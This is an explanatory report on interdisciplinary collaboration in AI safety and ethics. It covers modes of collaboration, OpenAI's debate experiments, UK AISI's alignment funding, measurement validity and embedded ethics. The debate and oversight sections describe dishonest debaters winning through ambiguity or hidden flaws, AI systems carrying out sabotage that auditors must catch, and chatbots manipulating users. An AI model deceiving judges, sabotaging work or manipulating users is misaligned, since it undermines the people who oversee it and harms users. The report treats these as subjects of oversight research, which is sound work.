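# Service, integration and contest: how the social sciences and humanities work with engineers on AI safety and ethics

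## Three ways for disciplines to work together

Interdisciplinary research draws on more than one academic discipline. Funders and universities have promoted it for decades, usually arguing that problems such as climate change are too complex for any single field. Social scientists, ethicists and humanities scholars are now joining work on artificial intelligence (AI) for the same reason. They advise the engineers and computer scientists who build AI systems, work beside them, supply them with data, or dispute what they are doing. All of this is called collaboration, but a sociologist's role can range from recruiting test users for an engineering team to arguing that the team is testing the wrong thing.

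AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as intended, study their inner workings, and build ways to monitor them and shut them down. Most of this is computer science, but someone also has to decide what counts as harm, whose values a model should follow, and who answers for a failure. Philosophers, lawyers, political scientists, psychologists, economists, and sociologists take part in those decisions. AI ethics overlaps with safety but deals more with fairness, privacy, and the treatment of the people AI systems affect.

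*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) examined how often technical AI research takes up ethical and social concerns, and found that teams of computer scientists alone now dominate such research. It offers three possible explanations: changing norms within computer science, a general shift from foundational to applied work, and the growth of computational social science, a hybrid field that uses computational methods to study society. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026), which draws lessons for AI research from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, cites an analysis of research outputs and funding documents in which Fishberg and Kropp found that disciplines often integrate their knowledge only superficially.

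Figures on team membership show who took part, but not on what terms. Anyone who complains that integration was superficial assumes that the disciplines should have been integrated, and a 2008 paper gives reasons to doubt this.

### The 2008 study and its target

*Logics of Interdisciplinarity*, by Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys, draws on an eighteen-month study of three fields in which natural scientists or engineers work with social scientists or artists. The study covered ten cases. Three were centres for environmental and climate research: the Tyndall Centre in Britain, Columbia University's Earth Institute and the Öko-Institut in Germany. Four involved ethnography in the IT industry, the close observation of how people live and work with computers: three corporations and the Institute for Software Research at the University of California, Irvine. Three were in art-science,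 in which artists and scientists run joint projects: a Master's programme at Irvine together with a digital arts network, the SymbioticA laboratory in Western Australia, and funding schemes that the Wellcome Trust and Arts Council England supported.

In the same project, Marilyn Strathern and Elena Khlinovskaya Rockhill studied a fourth field, research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics, and its dealings with geneticists. The 2008 paper does not cover that field. *Interdisciplinarity* (Barry and Born 2013), the essay collection that brought the scheme to a wider readership, includes a chapter by the two researchers. It also has chapters on anthropology and the medical humanities.

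None of the ten cases was an AI safety project. The closest were the IT corporations, where ethnographers and engineers worked for the same employer. The ten cases can show that a way of working exists and how it operates, but not how common it is.

The three authors argued against a view of interdisciplinarity that policymakers and many theorists took for granted. In this view, two or more established disciplines contribute roughly equally to a joint result, and their combined standards are used to judge it. This is still the usual view. Klein (2017), in *Typologies of Interdisciplinarity*, reports that most definitions treat integration as the "litmus test", although scholars in fields devoted to the critique of knowledge dispute this.

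Barry, Born and Weszkalnys began by arguing that disciplines are internally divided, not closed blocks that need joining together. Theorists and experimenters in high-energy physics work quite differently, physical and human geographers more differently still, and such divisions can last a long time without breaking a discipline apart. Crossing a boundary between disciplines therefore does not by itself make research more open, and synthesis can even make it less so. In climate research, the expectation of synthesis gave social scientists a predefined role. They were to supply an account of "society" or "the economy", which acts on the climate and feels its effects, and a mathematical model would combine this account with the natural scientists' own. Everyone contributes to such a model, but they may do so without changing their idea of the problem.

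Another difficulty was that some fields began because people were dissatisfied with the existing disciplines, not because they wanted to combine them. The old disciplines' standards are a poor way to judge work that sets out to dispute those standards.

### The three modes

The authors replaced the single picture with three proposed modes, or ways disciplines can relate to one another. The modes are ideal types, which are simplified models for comparison with real cases, and one field can contain more than one of them.

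In the integrative mode (in full, integrative-synthesis), researchers combine the concepts and methods of their disciplines into a joint product. This is the old view of how disciplines work together, now one possibility among several. Such work may change how the participants think, but is not guaranteed to.

In the service mode (subordination-service), people in one discipline work on questions set by another and supply what it lacks. Environmental social scientists do this when they accept natural scientists' definition of a problem and look for ways to get the public to act on it. Artists do it when they make scientific images attractive to people who would never read the research. The division of labour is hierarchical and tends to keep each discipline stable, but either discipline can rank higher. In some projects, scientists provided equipment and resources for work that artists had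 conceived, and some engineers in the IT industry worked in the service of ethnographers. Vienni-Baptista, Fletcher and Lyall (2023), whose anthology *Foundations of Interdisciplinary and Transdisciplinary Research* reprints the passage on the modes, identify service as the mode that critics of collaboration between natural and social scientists have used most.

In the agonistic (or agonistic-antagonistic) mode, people work together because they want to contest or go beyond what existing disciplines assume about how to know things or what there is to know. The result is not a sum of the contributing disciplines. Some of the ethnographers in the IT industry worked this way. They opposed the engineers' narrow view of what a device is and what people do with it, but they also opposed their own side's established sociological approaches to technology. *Theorizing Interdisciplinarity*, Nutting's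 report of a 2019 lecture by Born, lists cybernetics, the medical humanities, and science and technology studies (the social study of how scientists and engineers work) as other examples.

The word "agonistic" comes from the Greek for a contest. The authors took it from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, for whom antagonism is part of what makes anything political, and applied it to knowledge. Here it describes a relation to disciplinary assumptions, not bad temper between colleagues. Born (2010), in *For a Relational Musicology*, adds that the mode need not involve open conflict between the new field and the old ones. Colleagues can be courteous while dismantling the premises of both their home disciplines, and a team in the service mode may still quarrel over deadlines.

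*How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) links agonistic research with fragmentation, insularity and plurality, and notes that the usual classifications of research seldom capture it. Measuring interdisciplinarity by the degree of integration will therefore undercount it. Insularity is also a problem, since scholars who define themselves against neighbouring disciplines may end up talking mainly to each other. Barry, Born and Weszkalnys were more hopeful, arguing that people in such fields often try hard to influence the disciplines they came from and to redraw their boundaries.

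### Reasons for crossing disciplines

A mode is a relation between fields. The paper also identifies three logics, which are reasons for bringing fields together. Under the logic of accountability, the purpose is to make science answerable to society, for instance through more contact between researchers and the public. Under the logic of innovation, the purpose is economic. For example, IT companies paid for ethnography because they hoped it would reveal wants that customers had never expressed and that market research had missed.

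In the logic of ontology, the philosopher's term for an account of what exists, the purpose is to change what researchers take the object of their research to be. Born and Barry (2009) give a clear example in *Art-Science*. In 2006 the artist Beatriz Da Costa released homing pigeons carrying small pollution sensors and GPS, which sent readings to a public website as the birds flew. Los Angeles then had 37 fixed monitoring stations for 17 million people. Da Costa's scientific collaborator, Rufus Edwards, pointed out that people in poor neighbourhoods breathe worse air than the nearest station records, while people on wealthy hillsides breathe better air. With moving sensors, researchers could treat air quality as a relation between pollution and the particular people who breathe it, rather than as a property of the air at a fixed point. Edwards wanted to build a full epidemiological study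 around this new object of research.

*What can science and technology studies learn from art and design?* defines the logic of ontology more loosely, as covering collaborations that bring about something that would not have happened otherwise. Almost any successful collaboration would meet that condition, including one that only produced a better sensor. The stricter sense, a change in what people take the object to be, is the useful one.

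British funding for art-science shows why modes and logics need separate names. The Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research, began its programme in 1996 to reach people who were wary of science or bored by it, an example of the logic of accountability. Some critics disliked this use of art as an instrument, and from the later 1990s several funding schemes were justified by appeals to innovation and the knowledge economy. Born and Barry observe that artists were in the service of science under both rationales, so the mode stayed the same when the logic changed.

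Writers often confuse the modes with the logics. Vienni-Baptista and colleagues introduce the three modes as "three logics". *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025), an essay on AI interfaces that calls for research that can transform what it studies, contrasts the service and integrative modes with an "ontological" interdisciplinarity, where one would expect the agonistic mode. The mistake is understandable, because the 2008 study found a special link between the agonistic mode and the logic of ontology in all three fields it examined. But the two can occur separately, since a company may well hire critics of engineering for purely commercial reasons.

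### Multi-, inter- and transdisciplinary

The older terms "multidisciplinary", "interdisciplinary" and "transdisciplinary" classify collaboration differently from this scheme. Klein dates this vocabulary to a 1970 conference co-sponsored by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In multidisciplinary work, people from several disciplines address one topic, each in their own way, and the disciplines stay as they were. The standard example is a conference at which a lawyer, an economist and a programmer speak in turn. Interdisciplinary work, in the narrow sense, is an attempt to integrate the perspectives. Transdisciplinary work goes beyond or against disciplinary norms by fusing disciplines, starting from a practical problem, or giving weight to the knowledge of people outside universities.

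Some scholars have compared the many resulting labels to the tower of Babel. Klein defends them as a record of how ideas about research have changed. Barry, Born and Weszkalnys thought these definitions had produced little analysis, and used "interdisciplinarity" to cover them all.

They specified in a note where each mode can occur. The integrative mode occurs only in interdisciplinary work. The service mode occurs in interdisciplinary and multidisciplinary work, which makes sense, since an expert can fill a gap in someone else's project without either field changing. The agonistic mode occurs in interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary work but never in multidisciplinary work, where nobody questions the disciplines themselves. Nutting describes the integrative mode as producing something like multidisciplinarity. That contradicts the note, and the note is right, because integration merges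 the disciplines' concepts and multidisciplinary work leaves them separate.

### Four tests, and one project arranged three ways

The name of a project seldom gives its mode away. "Embedded ethics", for example, means placing ethicists or social scientists inside a technical project from early on, and the phrase tells a reader where the ethicist sits and not much else. Four questions are more informative:

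- Who sets the question?
- Whose concepts can change?
- Who judges the result?
- Who can alter or stop the project?

These four tests come from this report, not the 2008 paper. The tests of question, concepts and judge follow fairly closely from the definitions of the modes, but the test of who can alter or stop the project does not, because a relation between bodies of knowledge doesn't determine who controls the budget.

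A hypothetical company wants to know whether its chatbot manipulates users, so it brings a philosopher and a sociologist into a project with its engineers.

In the service mode, engineers set the question and other disciplines help them answer it. Suppose the engineers have already decided that an answer is manipulative if it shifts a user's stated opinion by more than a fixed amount. They ask the philosopher to write trial conversations on disputed moral topics and the sociologist to find raters in several countries. Both do this well, but nobody may revise the engineers' definition. The engineers judge the work by whether the scores come out the same on a second run, and the head of product decides what happens to the chatbot. This arrangement isn't necessarily bad. If the definition is sound, the company gets a better test than its engineers would have made alone.

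The definition may be unsound, however, because a good argument shifts opinions too. In an integrative version of the project, the group drafts the question together, so the philosopher can raise this problem at the outset and propose defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The engineers reply that they can't observe anyone's reasoning directly in a conversation log. After some weeks, the group agrees to measure whether users keep their new opinion once they learn how the chatbot persuaded them. To reach this agreement, the philosopher gives up the cases that no one could detect and the engineers give up scoring answers one at a time. Reviewers from each field judge the outcome by their own field's standards, but the head of product still decides what to do about the chatbot.

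An agonistic version would start by doubting that manipulation is a property of the chatbot's answers at all. The company earns more the longer people stay, the interface rewards them for coming back, and some of them are lonely. Perhaps manipulation lies in the relation between these things, as bad air did for Da Costa and Edwards. On this sociotechnical view, an AI system consists of people and institutions as well as software. The engineers would have to give up their assumption that they can test a model apart from its setting, and the sociologist would have to give up the habit of studying a product from outside after its release, since the group now wants to vary the prices and the interface and watch what users do.

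It is unclear who would judge such work. A benchmark score would miss half of it and a sociology journal's referees would miss the other half, so the group has to argue for a standard of success as well as meet it. A programme can close for lack of an agreed standard. According to Nutting, this happened to the art-science programme at Irvine, where Da Costa taught, because the university could not find criteria by which it had institutional value.

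In this last version, too, the head of product can ignore everything the group finds. The company could change that by contract in any of the three arrangements. A sociologist in the service version who can veto the release has more control over the chatbot than an agonistic group that only submits a severely critical analysis. A project can therefore do well on question, concepts and judges without changing who makes the decision. Outside scholars are then most exposed to the charge of legitimation, which is that their presence makes a decision appear justified whether or not they changed it.

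## The service mode: answering questions that engineers have set

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it wanted to hire social scientists, and Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explained why. To train an AI system to do what people want, developers can ask people many questions, train a model on the answers, and then train the system to score well according to that model. This works only if the answers are good, but people have biases, lack expertise, and cannot follow very long chains of reasoning. Their answers also depend on wording; OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), mentions that people judge an action differently depending on whether the question includes the word "morally". How badly these problems would damage the training is a question about people, and Irving and Askell thought that machine-learning researchers lacked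 the background to answer it.

### People in place of machines

Their main example was debate, a training method that Irving and two colleagues had proposed in 2018. Two AI systems give rival answers to a question and argue for them. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the systems are trained to win. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who had thought of neither point, picks Bali.

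The hope behind debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so debaters who care only about winning will end up telling the truth. A prejudiced judge could undermine this, because the best way to win would then be to play to the prejudice. Irving and Askell therefore expected debate to improve the verdicts of judges above a certain ability and worsen those of weaker judges, but they did not know which group most people belong to.

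No AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed giving all three roles to people. Two debaters, one of them instructed to lie, argue in front of a judge. The experimenters know the right answer and see whether the honest debater wins. The experiment involves no machine learning, so a psychologist with no training in that field could run it.

An experiment in which people debate before a judge is hard to design. The judge must not know the answer but needs some facts to check. The lie has to be plausible, and the debaters need practice, since a win over clumsy liars is weak evidence about a machine that may lie fluently. Irving and Askell built a prototype in which the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Each debater draws rectangles and makes claims about what is inside them, and at the end each may reveal a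 single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the disagreement into smaller and smaller areas. But a judge could undermine the experiment by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible. A human liar would run out of details, so the honest player would win for a reason that might not hold for a machine.

In another trial, experts in theoretical computer science debated before a lay judge, who believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. When Irving and Askell let judges interrupt in a second debate, every judge picked the honest side.

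As these mishaps show, the social scientist's contribution was to be mostly experimental design: choosing tasks, removing giveaways, finding enough participants, and training debaters and judges. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether they could tell good judges from bad ones, whether skill in judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals. Encouraged by Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, they hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

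This is the service mode by the four tests, though a fairly open version of it. Machine-learning researchers set the main question, whether the winning strategy in a debate is honest. They left smaller questions to their future colleagues and admitted that they could not specify all the experiments because they had no experience outside machine learning.

A bad result might lead the engineers to change the rules of debate or abandon the method. The social scientists had to give up more. Most of them study people as they are, but Irving and Askell described their goal as "engineering rather than science", so they were free to train the judges or drop the ones who did badly.

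In a forum thread, *[Link] OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, one commenter heard the invitation as "here's how you're allowed to help". Another, a social scientist, objected that the proposal was really cognitive science. In this commenter's view, it treated values as decision rules common to the whole species, an idea that anthropologists and sociologists mostly reject, and would produce an average that might fit no actual culture. This objection is a little unfair, because Irving and Askell wrote that values vary between cultures and that no learned model would apply everywhere. But they set the values of groups aside as a harder problem, and the experiment would give an anthropologist no way to bring them back.

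An answer key shows who was right in any one debate. The programme's success depends on whether its results still hold once machines replace the human debaters, which machine-learning researchers would judge. Irving and Askell valued negative results because developers could then switch methods, or others could press for policies to slow dangerous development. They gave the social scientists no say in whether OpenAI did either.

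### What became of the programme

Human experiments changed the debate method. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, credits OpenAI's studies with showing that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language or by building an argument with a flaw too well hidden to find. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity. Irving and two co-authors published a new version of debate in 2025 to deal with the hidden flaws, though the agenda notes that nobody had yet tested it.

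Other results were mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which reviews this work, still describes it as a "key need" to run experiments on whether human judges are good enough, six years after the original call. Irving has since written in a forum comment that the follow-up experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem of hidden flaws.

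Meanwhile AI models became able to argue, which removed the original reason for using human debaters. Some researchers also replaced the human judge with a model. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), a small language model judges arguments about 100 school mathematics problems. This is quick and cheap, but it can't show how easily people are fooled.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give a reason to keep using people as judges in debate experiments. They asked 507 participants to choose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy among those judging alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Participants who questioned a single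 AI adviser instead did not improve. Pooling the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not raise it further.

With AI models as judges, debate helped in some cases and hurt in others. The accuracy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A team that had tested debate only on that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about people. The human result is modest, however. People judging alone still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. The AI debaters also defended assigned positions and had not been trained to exploit these judges, whereas Irving and Askell had wanted to know how judges do against the best possible debaters.

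The UK AI Security Institute has become the main public sponsor of this line of work, though it did not fund that study. Irving is its chief scientist, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The institute's cognitive science agenda describes its first set of problems as "inspired by" the 2019 paper. The agenda calls for research on whether to give confident raters more weight, whether discussion or extra time improves their ratings, and how well proposed methods of supervision work with real people. It also covers the newer job of the human auditor, who must spot a rare act of sabotage by an AI system in a stream of almost entirely harmless work.

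The agenda belongs to the Alignment Project, a grant programme that began in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications and awarded its first 60 grants from a fund of £27 million. The programme supports cognitive science, among other fields, but none of the three projects the announcement describes is an experiment on human judges. The social scientists in those three projects are economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who apply the mathematics of incentives and information to the control of AI.

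The funder also sets the main question in UK AISI's Alignment Project. Under the institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project must help prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or help design systems that don't attempt them. Expert reviewers and a moderation board choose among the proposals. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

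UK AISI also does its own research on people. It says it has published large experiments on AI persuasion in *Science*, and it found that over a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. In June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, based on how real users ask them. This research on how AI affects people gives social scientists more to do than the 2019 programme did, when they mainly studied how well people could judge AI.

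### Few jobs, for a few kinds of researcher

Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist who had run experiments with thousands of participants and worked with computer scientists at Berkeley, was close to the ideal recruit for the 2019 programme. In the forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, Gates estimated that the field had between zero and two jobs a year for this kind of work. They suited people with doctorates in quantitative cognitive science or neuroscience who could also program and were familiar with machine learning. Gates wrote that an economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would not find one, although readers had taken the 2019 article's title to mean that AI safety needed social scientists in general.

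OpenAI had announced that the experiments would require no background in machine learning. But an applicant for a similar job at Google DeepMind told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding and included no questions about research on human subjects. UK AISI has put more weight on such research. Its job advertisement *Research scientist for behavioural science and AI research* lists significant experience of leading experiments with people as essential, along with good coding skills.

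Gates advised most social scientists who cared about AI risk to do something else. Those with the skills should go straight into technical research, and mathematically minded generalists should try theory or forecasting. Others might consider government policy, operations, coaching, or Gates's favourite, recruiting and teaching newcomers. Gates admired studies of the AI field, such as surveys of researchers' opinions, but thought only five to twenty excellent people were doing them and doubted there was room for thirty more. These are one person's impressions, from a post Gates called "a bit of a hot take", and they predate the British institute's hiring.

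Gates also writes in the post that running human experiments that copied AI experiments as closely as possible sounded "not fun", because Gates had gone into psychology to understand people and such experiments are not really about that. A psychologist who takes such a job may have to give up the questions that made psychology interesting.

The narrow profile excludes methods as well as people. Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss called it misguided to frame social issues only in quantitative terms, in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* comment excerpted in Experientia's *AI's social sciences deficit*. An ethnographer who spent months watching how a hospital ward uses an AI tool would have had little to offer the 2019 programme, however valuable the findings.

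### The case for service

Service may still be the right arrangement. If developers are going to rely on human judges to supervise systems more capable than the judges, someone needs to find out soon how often the judges get it wrong. A psychologist can start on that without first agreeing with the engineers about what human values are. Each side does what it is trained to do, and the results come in a form that engineers can use. A team could try out "Pool the votes by confidence and skip the discussion" next week, even if later studies overturn it. The OpenAI experiments exposed faults in a safety method while it was still being designed, when faults are easiest to fix.

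Social scientists may also gain from the arrangement. The British institute's agenda has scientific as well as engineering aims, and it compares weaker judges supervising a stronger system to representative democracy. Research on how groups of amateurs can check experts would be useful even if nobody ever used debate to train an AI system.

A division of labour can also give social scientists questions of their own. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI researchers study technical changes to models, while social scientists lead research on how the models affect the distribution of power and what will happen when companies release them. AI researchers would still help with the social scientists' questions by turning the desired behaviour into something measurable.

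The same paper gives an example of researchers who produced usable results but had no power over whether they were adopted. Early internal studies at Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to how the platforms selected content could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health, but the changes also reduced advertising revenue. The companies shut down the teams that had done the research and never adopted the changes at scale.

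Service can also do harm when it gives a careful answer to a badly framed question, because the answer makes the question look better than it is. In one common version of this mistake, researchers measure one thing and believe they have measured another. Social scientists have spent decades working on methods for catching this, and some scholars now want to bring those methods into machine learning.

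### Importing the science of measurement

In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach made an influential proposal of this kind at a conference on fairness in computing. Their starting point was that developers of AI systems often confuse what they want to know with the data they have. Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, criticizes such borrowing and uses their paper as the main example.

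A construct is something researchers care about but cannot observe directly, such as poverty, depression or a teacher's effectiveness. To study it, they choose a proxy, something observable that stands in for it, such as income, a questionnaire score or pupils' test results. Validity is how well the proxy captures the construct for a given purpose.

Health care provides the standard example. A hospital wants to give extra help to the patients who need the most care. Need is a construct that no database records directly, so developers may train a model to predict what each patient's care will cost instead. Imagine two equally sick patients, one with good insurance and one with none. Over a year, the insured patient's treatment costs $10,000. The uninsured patient puts off appointments, and the bills come to $4,000. A model that predicts both figures to the dollar has made no error by its developers'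 measure, yet it ranks the uninsured patient as less in need of care. More data and a better algorithm will not help, because the mistake was choosing cost as the thing to predict.

Researchers check whether a proxy looks plausible (face validity), covers every important part of the construct (content validity), and agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity). They also check that it doesn't reflect things it isn't supposed to measure, such as wealth (discriminant validity), that it predicts related outcomes, such as emergency admissions (predictive validity), and that it fits what theory leads them to expect (hypothesis validity). They look too at what happens to people when someone acts on the measure (consequential validity). Cost does tolerably on several of these checks, since sick people tend to cost more, but it fails on discriminant validity, because it also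 reflects wealth, and on consequential validity.

The verdict in a debate is also a proxy, in this case for the truth, and Irving and Askell proposed experiments to test its validity.

The mode of such borrowing depends on how much of the method engineers keep. If a psychologist persuades a hospital's developers to stop predicting cost, the developers have given up the idea that an accurate prediction is a good one, and the work has become integrative. If they keep predicting cost and add a validity statistic to the documentation, psychology has only supplied a missing part. Mussgnug places this kind of borrowing in the service mode, with accountability as its logic, and thinks engineers often borrow the methods in a reduced form.

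### Does borrowing a norm excuse the borrower?

Mussgnug, a philosopher at Stanford who used to work in AI, agrees that better measurement would improve AI systems. The worry is about what the borrowing takes for granted. The argument has four premises:

1. Established fields such as medicine and education have norms that developed to prevent many of the harms people now blame on AI.
2. People who apply AI to those fields' problems can avoid the norms because applied AI passes for a field of its own.
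3. Anyone who proposes to import the norms into applied AI accepts that it is a separate field.
4. Importing them makes the separation stronger, because a field with respectable methods looks more legitimate.

If all four hold, people who import norms to reduce the harms may be helping to preserve their cause.

The main evidence comes from education. In the early 2010s, researchers who applied machine learning to student data began to present their work as a discipline distinct from educational science. The field was then called learning analytics, and much of it is now called educational AI. They tended to judge a model by how well it predicted the data, without asking whether the data measured learning. Critics urged them to adopt the validation methods of educational science, and more and more of them did.

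Mussgnug describes three steps by which the methods lost much of their content. Practitioners imported them partly to fix a real problem and partly to show that their field was legitimate. They then reduced them to narrow technical requirements, keeping the kinds of validity that a statistical test can handle and neglecting questions such as what counts as learning, and for whom. Finally, they used the methods without the professional and scholarly structures that had supported them. A statistically valid measure of learning can still do harm if a school uses it to keep students under surveillance, or to grade them when it was designed to help them. Educational science also has principles about students' autonomy and teachers' discretion, but a validity test does not cover them.

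The case is persuasive about thinning, but some of its premises are weaker than others. The norms Mussgnug has in mind do exist. Medicine has strict rules on consent, and psychiatrists have procedures for ruling out alternative diagnoses. But such norms do not always work well even in their own fields. On the reduction of validity to statistics, Mussgnug cites the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron, who argued that psychologists measuring well-being relied on statistical tests and avoided the theoretical question of what well-being is. If psychologists thin out validation inside psychology, the separateness of applied AI can't be the whole explanation. Similarly, a school authority that rates teachers by a dubious metric is already working within education.

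It is also doubtful that practitioners escape accountability because their field is separate. Mussgnug points out that industry produced 96% of the largest AI models in 2020, and suggests that a field without inherited rules suits companies that want to sell quickly. But then the commercial motive may be the main cause, and a company that could no longer call its product "applied AI" would look for another way round the rules. Norms also need someone to enforce them. A medical board can discipline a doctor, and a journal can reject a psychologist's paper, but neither has much power over a software firm. Mussgnug writes that practitioners inside an established field "would already be accountable" to its standards, but in practice they would be accountable only to bodies able to enforce those standards on them.

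Whether importers accept the separation depends on how they make their case. Jacobs and Wallach could be read as telling developers about standards they should have been meeting all along, much as a building inspector explains the fire code to a careless builder. On that reading, they do not accept the separation. Mussgnug's point holds against writers who offer such standards as useful extras, which developers may feel free to decline.

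The claim that such borrowing strengthens the separation is plausible but thinly supported. Sociologists of science use the term "boundary work" for what people do to establish their field as distinct, and adopting respectable methods can be part of it. The idea is close to the charge of ethics washing, in which a company displays concern for ethics instead of changing what it does. But Mussgnug examines only educational AI at length, and doesn't compare it with a field that refused to borrow and was absorbed into its parent discipline as a result. Mussgnug is suitably cautious, and writes that borrowing "can" strengthen the separation.

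### Three ways forward, and a model with no home

Mussgnug offers three responses without choosing between them. One is to deny that applied AI is a discipline. Computer science is a discipline, but an economist who simulates a market on a computer is still doing economics. In the same way, someone who trains a model to screen patients for depression is doing psychiatry with a new tool, so psychiatry's standards apply from the start.

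Another option is to accept that applied AI has become a discipline and try to undo this. Politics and money shape disciplines as much as subject matter does, so disciplines can change. Journals in established fields could publish more applied AI work, and universities could give doctors and teachers more technical training. Where a home field exists, this seems the most promising of the three options, because it changes who reviews the work as well as what people call it.

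The remaining option is to keep applied AI as a discipline because its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Its practitioners can share techniques between areas of use and work together on problems that come from the technology itself, such as the difficulty of explaining a model's output. They would need better ways of working with other fields, and Mussgnug recommends looking for them in the literature on interdisciplinarity, including the scheme of Barry, Born and Weszkalnys.

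The idea that every application belongs to a discipline is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The same chatbot may tutor a child, comment on a rash and draft a tenancy agreement. Education researchers can advise on the tutoring and doctors on the rash, but neither field has authority over the training that shaped the model's behaviour in both.

Davies and colleagues resolve part of the difficulty by separating the company that builds a model from the one that puts it to a particular use. A firm that turns a chatbot into a reading tutor has entered education and can be held to its norms. But Davies and colleagues warn against leaving everything to such firms. If the builder ignores bias in the training data, every firm that uses the model has to decide whether to pay for correcting it, and those that do will be at a disadvantage.

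The builder still has decisions to make, and many of them don't clearly belong to any one field. Whether a debate between two machines leads a human judge to the truth is partly a question for psychology, but also for logic, law and computer science. No existing field has a complete set of norms for answering it, so researchers have to borrow from several. Mussgnug's argument is strongest for a model that predicts which students will drop out, and much weaker for the system behind a general chatbot. The warning about thinning still applies to the chatbot, since its builders can strip down a borrowed method just as easily.

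### Service in reverse

Engineers can also end up in the service role. *Reciprocal Collaboration* notes that humanities projects often ask computing experts to build tools without giving them a chance to pursue questions from their own field. For example, a historian with a grant to study 40,000 handwritten letters might need software to transcribe them. The historian sets the question without drawing on the computer scientist's ideas about language or vision, and, as the grant holder, can cancel the software. Other historians judge the result. If an existing program already does the job well enough, the computer scientist may spend two years adapting it and have nothing to publish in computer science.

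Scholars on both sides complain about this treatment. The paper compares it to "parachute" research in environmental science, where outside academics arrive, tell residents what their problems are, suggest general solutions and leave. In an interdisciplinary project, the equivalent is a specialist whom the team consults on one point but never on the project's overall direction. Humanities scholars report that technical colleagues borrow their terms without involving them, and that funding timetables leave no time to combine different views.

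One proposal is for partners to look from the start for results that would matter in both fields. In the historian's project, that might mean choosing letters whose spelling and handwriting current software cannot read, so that the computer scientist has a research problem too. Work on documenting data shows that each field can learn from the other. In 2020 Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued that machine-learning researchers could learn from archivists how to collect and describe their data. Gebru and other colleagues also developed "datasheets", which record how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for. Researchers working with digital heritage collections have since adapted datasheets, making them machine-readable so that they work with existing catalogues.

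## Embedded ethics in research projects and university courses

Embedded ethics brings ethicists into a technical project or a computing course, instead of transferring their methods to another field. Methods tend to lose something in such a transfer, as the validation methods of educational science did. Supporters present the outcome of embedded ethics as the joint work of both fields, which makes it the main candidate for the integrative mode in AI.

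"Embedded ethics" refers to two different activities. Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, observe that in AI the term mostly refers to teaching engineers some ethics, which they then apply themselves. The other activity is bringing someone already trained in ethics into a project. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other, because an ethicist on a project has to influence a product, while a philosopher in a classroom has to influence people who may build products years later.

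### An ethicist on the development team

McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) argued in *Embedded ethics* for placing ethicists in teams that develop medical AI. Their group at the Technical University of Munich included ethicists, social scientists and a roboticist. By one count, public and private bodies had already issued 84 documents of ethical principles for AI, but most developers had no training in applying them. A programmer who accepts the principle of respect for a patient's autonomy, for example, still has to decide what a care robot should do when a confused patient refuses medicine. Ethics committees could not provide the missing guidance because they usually saw an application only when clinical trials began, after much of the design work was done.

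The Munich group therefore wanted an ethicist to take part in every stage, from planning, programming and testing to clinical use. Ideally the ethicist would be a dedicated member of the team. If a project couldn't afford this, an ethicist from elsewhere could regularly attend its meetings. Developers shouldn't call an ethicist only when they noticed a problem, because they might miss some.

The ethicist's job is to identify an issue, find out what others have written about it, and offer the team several defensible ways to proceed. McLennan and colleagues want ethicists to state which ethical theory they are using, but do not prescribe one. Their model is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years inside Harvard's Wyss Institute for Biologically Inspired Engineering, where she attended laboratory meetings, co-wrote papers and helped draft research protocols.

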